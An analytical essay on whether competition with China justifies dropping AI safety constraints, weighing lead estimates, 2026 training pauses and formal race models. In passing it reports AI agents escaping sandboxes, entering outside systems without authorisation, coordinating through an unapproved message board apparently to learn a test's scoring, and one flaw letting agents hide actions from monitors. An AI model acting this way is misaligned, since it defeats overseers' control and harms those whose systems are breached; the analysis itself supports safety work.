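Tests before release show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it deceives the people who use it. Containment and monitoring begin earlier, while the developer is still training the model. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, work inside closed computing environments called sandboxes, and the developer checks records of what they do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses containment and monitoring as ways to limit the harm from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. A commitment to pause is a promise to stop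 training or releasing models until the safeguards are good enough.

Someone worried about China has little reason to drop all four. Weak security would help China catch up, which is why Aschenbrenner wants stronger security. Tests before public release may not delay military use of AI, since a government could use a model that the public never sees. The emergency claim therefore makes most sense as a reason to drop containment, monitoring and commitments to pause, which can slow the training of the next model. It could also apply to tests that a developer runs before using a new model in its own research.

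### How developers' rules depend on their rivals

Developers have already made some of their promises conditional on what competitors do. In 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

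Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reports.

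The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, when people are most likely to claim an emergency.

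The change also reverses the burden of proof. Walzer and Primoratz want strong evidence before a leader sets a moral rule aside. Under the new policy, Anthropic needs strong evidence before its commitment to delay applies, so it has no such commitment when it is unsure about its rivals. Anthropic also made the change in advance, acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

In Anthropic's defence, a company can be careful without having promised to be. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had kept the clause about the company's lead but added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though the policy didn't require it to. But people make promises mainly for the occasions when keeping them is hard, and a company that hasn't promised to pause can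 decide not to.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has a narrower clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI has since published another document for legal purposes, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

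If OpenAI kept to those conditions, it could loosen its safeguards only when doing so made little difference, for example because criminals could already get the same help from the rival's model. This is a more modest plea than that of Walzer's leader, who knows he is doing serious harm and claims he has to. The weak point is that OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

Neither company limits its clause to Chinese rivals. Ferguson distinguishes the race between a few companies from the race between two superpowers, and people often use the danger in one to justify haste in the other. If another American company overtook Anthropic, no dictatorship would follow. Anthropic fears that a careless competitor's poor safeguards would cause a catastrophe, so it has to explain how weakening its own commitments would help prevent one.

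Anthropic's answer is that a company near the front can do safety research and influence the rest of the industry. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi goes through complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including one about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei is more guarded, writing that a company can still set an example from behind, though with less force. He also denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing all the same, and is pushing others to race too. On Amodei's account, first place is useful to Anthropic's purpose but not necessary.

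The American government has mostly declined to impose constraints, which is different from telling developers to drop the ones they have. It has applied some direct pressure, and thezvi reports that Amodei lists a clash with the Department of War among the stands that have hurt Anthropic. But that dispute was about what the military could use Anthropic's models for, not how the company tests or contains them.

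### The claim to be tested

The table sets out how these sources answer the questions at the start.

| Source | Danger | When | What would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | A dictatorship with superintelligence dominates the free world | About 2027 | None of the four constraints |
| White House, March 2026 | America loses its dominance in AI | No date | State laws that conflict with that aim |
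| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Careless developers set the pace | "Not yet arisen" | The unconditional commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system | When it happens | Some safeguards, within limits |

Aschenbrenner describes the worst danger but wants to keep the constraints, while the organisations that have loosened constraints or resisted new ones cite lesser dangers. A full emergency claim has to combine the worst danger with a call to drop constraints. The claim would be roughly that within the next few years China may build superintelligence before the United States and use it to gain lasting control over other countries, so American developers must train their next models without the containment, monitoring or pauses that would let China get there first. Neither Aschenbrenner nor these organisations make quite that claim, but anyone who wants to drop constraints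 because of an emergency needs to believe something like it.

Walzer would ask whether the danger is horrifying and imminent. A dictatorship's lasting control over other peoples comes close to the enslavement he had in mind, but a loss of markets or prestige does not. People disagree about whether a Chinese victory would lead to such control, and Aschenbrenner himself writes that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions. As for imminence, 2027 is a date for the technology, and domination would follow only if China also got there first, turned its lead into military power and decided to use it. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the last chance to prevent domination may come years before it happens, but the judges in the Danube dams case accepted such an argument only when the distant danger was certain.

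### Whether a test made for war applies

Harming the residents was part of the plan when British crews bombed German houses, whereas a developer that skips a safety check does not want anyone to be hurt and gains nothing if they are. But the raids fell on the enemy's cities, while an AI system that escaped human control would endanger everybody, including the developer's fellow citizens and people in countries that have no part in the race.

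There is a good case that the developer therefore has less to justify. Noncombatant immunity forbids deliberate attacks, and dropping a safety constraint is not an attack, so it needs no special exception. We often accept unintended risks to bystanders. Most of us think an ambulance driver may endanger pedestrians by speeding to hospital if the patient is sick enough. The raids were also certain to kill people, while dropping a constraint may harm nobody. And many of those at risk also stand to benefit. If racing saved Americans from domination by a dictatorship, they would share in the gain, whereas the residents of Hamburg gained nothing from being bombed. The decision-makers would be in danger too, unlike the ministers who chose German targets.

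The case for a heavier burden starts from the number of people at risk. In the earlier calculation, Cherwell's plan came to 46 million units of harm, with each death counting as 100. Suppose that an unintended death counts as only 1, and that loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system acting against their interests, would kill all 8 billion people. Dropping a constraint would then do as much expected harm as Cherwell's plan if it raised the chance of loss of control by about 0.6 percentage points. If loss of control would kill a tenth of humanity, the figure would be about 6 points. These numbers are only illustrations, and loss of control might kill far fewer people, or nobody. But they show that a lack of bad intentions cannot settle the matter when the possible harm is so large.

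Loss of control would also be hard to undo. The case for reviewing emergency measures depends on someone being able to stop them, as Churchill could have stopped the raids on any night of the war. If a government dropped its constraints and later learned that the race was less close than it had feared, it could restore them only if nothing had gone badly wrong in the meantime.

People in neutral countries have perhaps the strongest complaint. A family in Kenya has no vote in American elections and no influence over Anthropic or OpenAI, though the race endangers them too. If a Chinese victory would bring a dictatorship over the whole world, they would also be better off if America prevented it. But if it would only cost America its leading position, they would be risking their lives for another country's advantage, so an emergency claim based on national primacy gives them very little reason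 to accept the danger.

The emergency claim also raises the question of who may decide. A government at war at least claims to act for its people, and Lang thinks this is why it has to take its chances of success so seriously. A private company has no such standing, even with its own country's citizens. Coady meant to embarrass Walzer by asking why a huge corporation could not plead supreme emergency, but an AI developer that loosens its safeguards to keep up with a rival comes close to making that plea.

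The two conditions still apply, because they never depended on an intention to harm. Lazar's commander does not want to kill any civilians, but he still has to choose the snipers over the artillery. Likewise, a developer who could meet the danger with less risk to the public must do so, and exposing people to a grave risk for nothing is just as wrong as harming them for nothing. Intention does affect how much justification is needed. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill civilians deliberately could still allow a developer to drop a constraint in some circumstances, and each life at risk should probably count for less than it would if the developer meant to take it. So if dropping a particular constraint would add almost nothing to the danger, it needs much less justification than bombing a city. But the developer cannot rely on its good intentions alone, and would have to produce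 evidence that the added danger is that small.

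## Is dropping AI safety constraints necessary?

Someone who wants to drop safety constraints so that America beats China has to believe that America would lose its lead by keeping them. Whether that is true depends on how long the lead is and how much time the constraints take. Even if they take a lot of time, dropping them is unnecessary if something less dangerous would protect the lead well enough, or would remove the threat that makes the lead matter.

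### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI estimated the difficulty of each task and the capability of each model from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times DeepSeek's.

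DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. On one mathematics competition DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so the two countries look level on tests like that. On a set of hacking challenges, the scores were 32 and 71 per cent. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, which CAISI had kept private so that developers could not train on it, they were 44 and 78. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. An American agency might still favour American models without meaning to, but Epoch AI, a private research group, has reached a similar figure. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

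Epoch AI also reports a gap of four months since January 2026, which people could easily mistake for an update. This figure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models, regardless of country. If an American company released a better open model, the gap would shrink without bringing China any closer. A Chinese company that kept its best model closed could be less than four months behind the frontier.

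| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Best public models from each country | To April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | American frontier and Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open models from any country | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek | Its own model and American ones, on tests it chose | April 2026 | About 2 months |

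Caixin Global (2026) reports a fifth figure, from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. This figure is harder to use because it gives the gap in scores rather than in time. It could represent a few weeks of work or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

Even a gap in months depends on how one measures it. Developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the gap. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in December. The gap is 11 months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model has beaten, and five if measured from the July model, which it has not reached. Drawing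 a line between the two American scores puts 110 in April, which makes the gap eight months. Someone who wanted to alarm Congress could report five months without lying, though scaling01 prefers the last method and CAISI also drew trend lines.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company. Tests of public models that spring would have missed part of the American lead. Chinese developers may also have been holding models back.

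*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" of Chinese models. Eight months is a reasonable working figure for the lead, and four a reasonable pessimistic one. Both are shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner hoped for.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Until 2026, estimates of how much time safety measures take were mostly guesses. That year OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training, which provides better evidence.

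OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release. This stage of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. When OpenAI published the paper on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

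The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

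In the summer, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the pause as a response to incidents in which Claude models got into outside computer systems without permission. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September, but some environments were still paused, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. In the autumn, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text.

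| Pause | What stopped | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Training resumed by 18 August, except for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October, after repairs |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Most training resumed by 1 September |
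| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | Start moved from November to January |

OpenAI's two halts total 25 days, about a tenth of an eight-month lead, and Anthropic's autumn delay is about a sixth of it. If the lead is only four months, the shares rise to about a fifth and a third, which are much harder to dismiss. But a country's lead is that of its most advanced company. OpenAI and Google keep working while Anthropic waits, so America loses ground only if its leading company stops, and only until another American company passes it.

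This distinction matters because the companies mostly worry about each other. In the same passage, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Techtrenches.dev quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. These are real disadvantages for Anthropic, but they don't show that China gained the same amount of time.

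Some constraints slow a developer continuously. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its models' tool use and estimates that they need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitor. A developer that had this overhead on all its work and could not buy more chips would take twelve months to do ten months' work. It would lose two months a year, so an eight-month lead over a rival that monitored nothing would last four years. The actual delay should be shorter, since the overhead applies only to running models under monitoring and OpenAI can buy more chips. Even so, monitoring could end up delaying a developer more than all the pauses.

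On the other hand, dropping a constraint saves less time than it seems to. Both of OpenAI's halts came after containment had failed, and engineers were repairing defences that might have prevented the halts if they had been good enough. A developer that removed its defences could avoid halting only by carrying on while its agents attacked other people's computers, and the owners of those computers might object.

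A better reply from people who want to drop the constraints is that the pauses were short because the standards were low, and that standards high enough to make superintelligence safe would take far longer to meet. Some of the strongest advocates of caution agree with the second claim. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scorns Anthropic's new rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to go from improving itself to far surpassing people, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

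If Lifland is right, no developer can make superintelligence safe within the lead it has. But that justifies dropping a constraint only if the constraint itself takes years. A developer whose lead is too short for a three-year pause can still take 11 days to find out how its agents are escaping. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, as saying that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. That is sensible, though nobody would know how much time a constraint takes until the work is done. A government could deal with this by deciding in advance how much of the lead it is willing to give up.

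### Chips and stolen models

America could also protect its lead by slowing China down. The main way it does so now is by restricting sales of advanced chips.

The best evidence that limiting Chinese developers' access to chips helps is how little computing power they have used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 18 times as much computation as DeepSeek used for V3.1, a weaker model released in the same month. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and some Chinese models used more computation than DeepSeek's. But if a shortage of chips is holding Chinese developers back, a government that wants a longer lead should start by limiting their access to chips.

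The evidence against export controls is that China has kept up despite them. DW reports that Chinese companies responded by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology, and have cut their lag from as much as five years to a few months. A five-year lag is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which the gap since 2023 has never exceeded 14 months. Still, an average gap of seven months is small for a country under such controls, though nobody can know how much smaller it would have been without them. The controls also give China a strong reason to make better chips of its own.

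The American government has not used this option fully. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the government allows Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China under licence. There may be good commercial or diplomatic reasons for the sales, but a government that lets its rival buy advanced chips cannot easily claim that it has to endanger the public to stay ahead.

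One advantage of protecting model weights is that it doesn't slow anyone else's research. If spies copy the weights of the best American model, China gets in an afternoon what might have taken it eight months. Anthropic told investors that it had postponed pretraining to strengthen its protection against theft, and Amodei cites security in his essay as one reason for the delay, so the longest delay in the table was partly an attempt to protect the lead.

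Suppose that a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead. A six-week delay to improve security then saves more time than it uses, on average, if it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points. That is a large reduction, and six weeks of work may well not achieve it. But anyone who objects to the delay also has to count the months that would be lost to a theft. Dropping constraints also does nothing to prevent theft. If a laboratory with poor security trains its models faster, its rival will have a better model to steal.

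Security also cannot stop Chinese researchers from making their own discoveries or from training their models on the answers that American models give, and it is hard to get right. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. If a company's own AI agents can evade its monitors, a foreign intelligence service may well be able to do so too.

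### Deterrence

Deterrence would address the threat itself, since America would not need to win the race if it could stop China from taking advantage of a victory. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first through covert means and cyberattacks, then perhaps by attacking its data centres if those failed. Knowing this, neither side would make such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to nuclear deterrence and think something like it already exists because AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

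Critics doubt that the comparison holds. A missile launch is easy to see, but even the people running an AI project may not know when it becomes dangerous. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but striking earlier risks starting a conflict over a project that posed no danger. States could also spread their computing across many sites or put it underground. Defenders can reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, and that sabotage can delay a project without destroying it.

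The necessity test depends mainly on whether deterrence is less dangerous than dropping constraints. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war that killed more people than the AI would have. A threat limited to cyberattacks is less dangerous but also less frightening. Deterrence alone therefore doesn't rule out dropping constraints, though fear of sabotage might give both governments a reason to negotiate.

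### A slowdown that both sides can check

Amodei's second essay summarised the three steps he proposed in September 2026. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Democratic governments and the industry would then regulate the pace of development together. Meanwhile, the United States would seek agreement with China on AI safety but keep its export controls. Amodei still thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable.

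He has since proposed legislation that includes a wait, which techtrenches.dev reports would be 60 to 90 days for every American frontier developer, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. Ninety days would use up more than a third of an eight-month lead if all other work stopped, but some work would continue because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the law covered all the leading American companies, none of them could maintain the national lead while another waited. A longer wait would therefore require either a longer lead or a slowdown in China too.

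Governments have made a start on cooperation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to hold talks, which the White House said would take place by November. It is not clear whether the talks have happened. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA reports that no written statement mentioned the agreement, and that in the same week Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

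The main objection to relying on an agreement is that neither side could check it in time. An agreement that only America kept would be worse than none, because China would catch up while American developers waited. Checking is hard even within one country. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining run or will see the run begin, so the public has only the company's word that it was delayed. Outsiders who cannot confirm a pause in San Francisco will have more trouble confirming one in Hangzhou. Arms control treaties have taken years to negotiate, and by Aschenbrenner's dates there may be only one year left.

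This objection is strong against an agreement that depends on trust, but weaker against one that limits things inspectors can see. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of power, and inspectors could count the chips and check their use. Evaluators inside the companies could check some of what inspectors can't see. METR and Redwood found flaws at OpenAI that outsiders would never have seen, which is encouraging, but they had not checked the fixes. China would have to accept similar inspectors and evaluators, and there is little sign so far that it will.

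America also need not choose between an agreement and its lead, as the objection assumes it must. It could offer a slowdown, keep its constraints and continue developing AI while the two sides talked. Lifland would go further and pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". His plan is close to what the necessity condition requires. Walzer thought the Americans should have tried negotiating before they bombed Hiroshima, and a government that has barely begun to talk to China has little basis for saying that talks have failed.

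### Comparing the options

Lazar's method lets us compare these alternatives with the proposal to drop constraints. Each option is a pair, [risk imposed, risk averted], measured in percentage points of the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that loss of control and permanent domination by a dictatorship would be equally bad, so the two kinds of risk have equal weight. All the numbers here are invented.

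Dropping constraints, written [6, 8], adds six percentage points to the chance of loss of control and takes eight off the chance of domination. The alternative is to keep the constraints, protect the model weights, tighten export controls and negotiate. This also adds risk, since tighter controls might anger China, but only one point. The table compares dropping constraints with doing nothing and with three versions of the alternative, which differ in how well it works.

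| Compared with | Extra risk imposed by dropping constraints | Extra risk averted | Does dropping them pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, [0, 0] | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| An effective alternative, [1, 6] | 5 | 2 | No |
| A middling alternative, [1, 3] | 5 | 5 | No |
| A feeble alternative, [1, 1] | 5 | 7 | Yes |

Dropping constraints is unnecessary if there is an effective alternative, because people would face five extra points of risk to avoid two. If the only alternative is weak, they would face five extra points to avoid seven, so dropping constraints passes the necessity test. It starts to pass when the alternative averts less than three points of risk.

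Weighting imposed risk and averted risk equally is generous to the case for dropping constraints, because many of the people at risk live in countries that have no part in the race. If imposed risk counted twice as much as averted risk, the five extra points would count as ten, and dropping constraints would be worse than even the weak alternative.

A real case is closer to the effective alternative if the lead is long compared with the time the constraints take. On the evidence of 2026, the lead was around eight months and the pauses took weeks, so keeping the constraints used up a modest part of the lead. This would change if tests showed that the best unreleased Chinese model was a month behind, because even a six-week pause would then let China pass. It would also change if there were evidence that a constraint takes six months for each new model. Before accepting such evidence, a judge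 should ask whether it concerns China or only a rival American company.

The result also depends on whether the alternatives work. Export controls would be much less useful if Chinese developers trained a frontier model entirely on their own chips. Proof that spies had already copied the best American weights would make better security look like a failure, but it would also undermine the case for dropping constraints, since the spies could copy the next model too. Talks would be a weak alternative if China refused all inspection, but a much stronger one if it let inspectors into even one large data centre.

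Finally, the six points of imposed risk also need evidence. When OpenAI's agents tested its sandboxes in September, they found ways out, which suggests that they needed containing. If a constraint caught nothing for years, even as models became more capable, dropping it might add only two points of risk instead of six. Dropping it would then impose one extra point to avert two, and would pass even against the effective alternative. A developer could make that case for a particular test or safeguard without claiming an emergency. It could not use the same evidence to justify dropping the rest, because each constraint has to be compared with the option of keeping it and dropping only the others.

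## Would dropping AI safety constraints work?

Even if every alternative proved weak and dropping safety constraints passed the test of necessity, doing so would still have to make America more likely to achieve the goal it was taking the risk for. The danger in the emergency claim is lasting Chinese domination, so only lasting security from China could justify the risk. People who want to race usually measure success by who builds superintelligence first, but building it first is only a step towards that security, just as stopping the enemy column was only a step towards saving the town.

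### How finishing first can backfire

To be secure, America has to build superintelligence before China does, keep control of it, and turn its lead into lasting security before China catches up or attacks. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of these three steps succeeding, if each estimate assumes the earlier steps worked.

Suppose that with safety constraints America has a 0.70 chance of being first, a 0.90 chance of keeping control if it is first, and a 0.50 chance of turning its lead into security if it keeps control. Its chance of achieving security is then 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.50, or 31.5 per cent. If dropping the constraints raises the chance of being first to 0.85 but lowers the chance of keeping control to 0.70, the chance of achieving security falls to 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 29.8 per cent, even though America is more likely to be first.

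With these numbers, dropping constraints helps only if the chance of keeping control stays above 0.70 × 0.90 / 0.85, or about 0.74. The chance of turning a lead into security does not affect this threshold as long as it is the same with or without the constraints. The table shows all the ways the race could end.

| Outcome | With constraints | Without constraints |
|---|---|---|
| China is first | 30% | 15% |
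| America is first but loses control | 7% | 25.5% |
| America is first and keeps control, but gains no lasting security | 31.5% | 29.75% |
| America gains lasting security | 31.5% | 29.75% |

The numbers are invented, and a difference of less than two percentage points in the chance of success would not be enough by itself to decide the question. The two policies differ much more in how they are likely to fail. Dropping constraints halves the chance that China gets there first but more than triples the chance that America loses control of its own system, which would endanger everybody.

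The example favors racing by counting every case in which China is first as a failure, though America might stay secure behind its nuclear weapons and its own slightly later systems. Even under this assumption, dropping constraints lowers the chance of success. When the danger is graver, a smaller improvement in the odds can justify a harmful measure, but there still has to be some improvement.

### Whether racing makes America first

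The gain from 0.70 to 0.85 assumes that China does not respond. Formal models of AI races give reasons to doubt this.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

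Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. With two teams and *e* = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's.

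If the two uninformed teams both cut safety, neither gains, because each still wins half the time, as it would if both were careful. If China responded to America by cutting safety too, America's chance of being first might rise only to 75 per cent. Its chance of success would then be about 26 per cent, and the chance of keeping control would have to stay above 84 per cent for dropping constraints to help. A supporter of racing can reply that Chinese developers may have few constraints left to drop. That would limit this response, though they could still put more money and chips into the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

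How a rival responds may depend on how far behind it is. In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race. A state far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it waits. A trailing state with a fair chance of winning may gamble if it badly wants to avoid losing, and may become more careful once it catches up. In the model, greater enmity between the states never reduces the risk of disaster.

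A slightly longer American lead could therefore make China more reckless, while a much longer one might make it give up. The model has three abstract levels of knowledge, so it can't show which response to expect from a country about eight months behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of risk, and similarly found that falling behind drove them to develop unsafely. But these players faced private risks in a game, so the result is weak evidence about how a government would behave.

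Keeping constraints may also reduce America's chance of being first by less than the example assumes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research and also copies the leader, and copying closes about 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month. As the gap shrinks, there is less to copy. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. If the leader speeds up, the wider gap gives the follower more to copy, which offsets some of the leader's gain.

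In a simplified version with constant speeds, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*δ*, where *v* is the leader's speed, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. The follower never overtakes a leader who moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's main calculation, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability, so the leader could slow down a great deal and still finish first.

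These results depend on the 12-month figure, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurement. The model shows how a leader could pause for longer than its lead, but it does not show that America can. There is also a limit to how far the leader can slow down. In Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. But that calculation leaves out foreign rivals. When Gan adds one, the rival overtakes companies moving at that pace after about 14 months. A country that kept very severe constraints could therefore lose the race,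 as supporters of racing fear.

### When racing is rational

In some models, racing is the rational choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and when the leading company's capability gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither company would change on its own. If the risk is moderate, the companies may either race or hold back. If it is high, holding back is the only equilibrium.

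Suppose that at full speed a company's own progress raises its profits by 30 per cent a year, while its rival's lowers them by 20 per cent, and that safety research moves at half the top speed of development. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both slow to the speed of safety research, their profits grow by 5 per cent and they run no risk. They do better by slowing down together if the effective risk of disaster from racing is more than 5 per cent a year. (In the paper's notation, the threshold is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *g* is the speed of safety research and *α* and *β* are the two effects on profits.)

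Companies in this model care only about their own profits. They count a disaster as the end of their business and ignore the harm to everyone else, so a risk that is rational for them may be far too high for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that holding back would be easier to sustain if companies took account of the wider harm. They think the model might also apply to America and China, but a government that is supposed to protect its citizens should not judge risk like a profit-maximising company.

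Racing can be rational even when it is certain to fail. *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that would each rather stop if the other stopped too. If they see each other's decisions immediately and each knows that the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. But if each thinks the other will probably never stop, and would learn of a stop only after a delay, both keep going until disaster strikes, and neither is making a mistake given what it believes. So showing that racing is the best response to a distrusted rival does not show that racing works.

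### Keeping control

The best recent evidence about control comes from AI agents that acted beyond what their developers had authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a message board nobody had approved, and that hundreds had joined in. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

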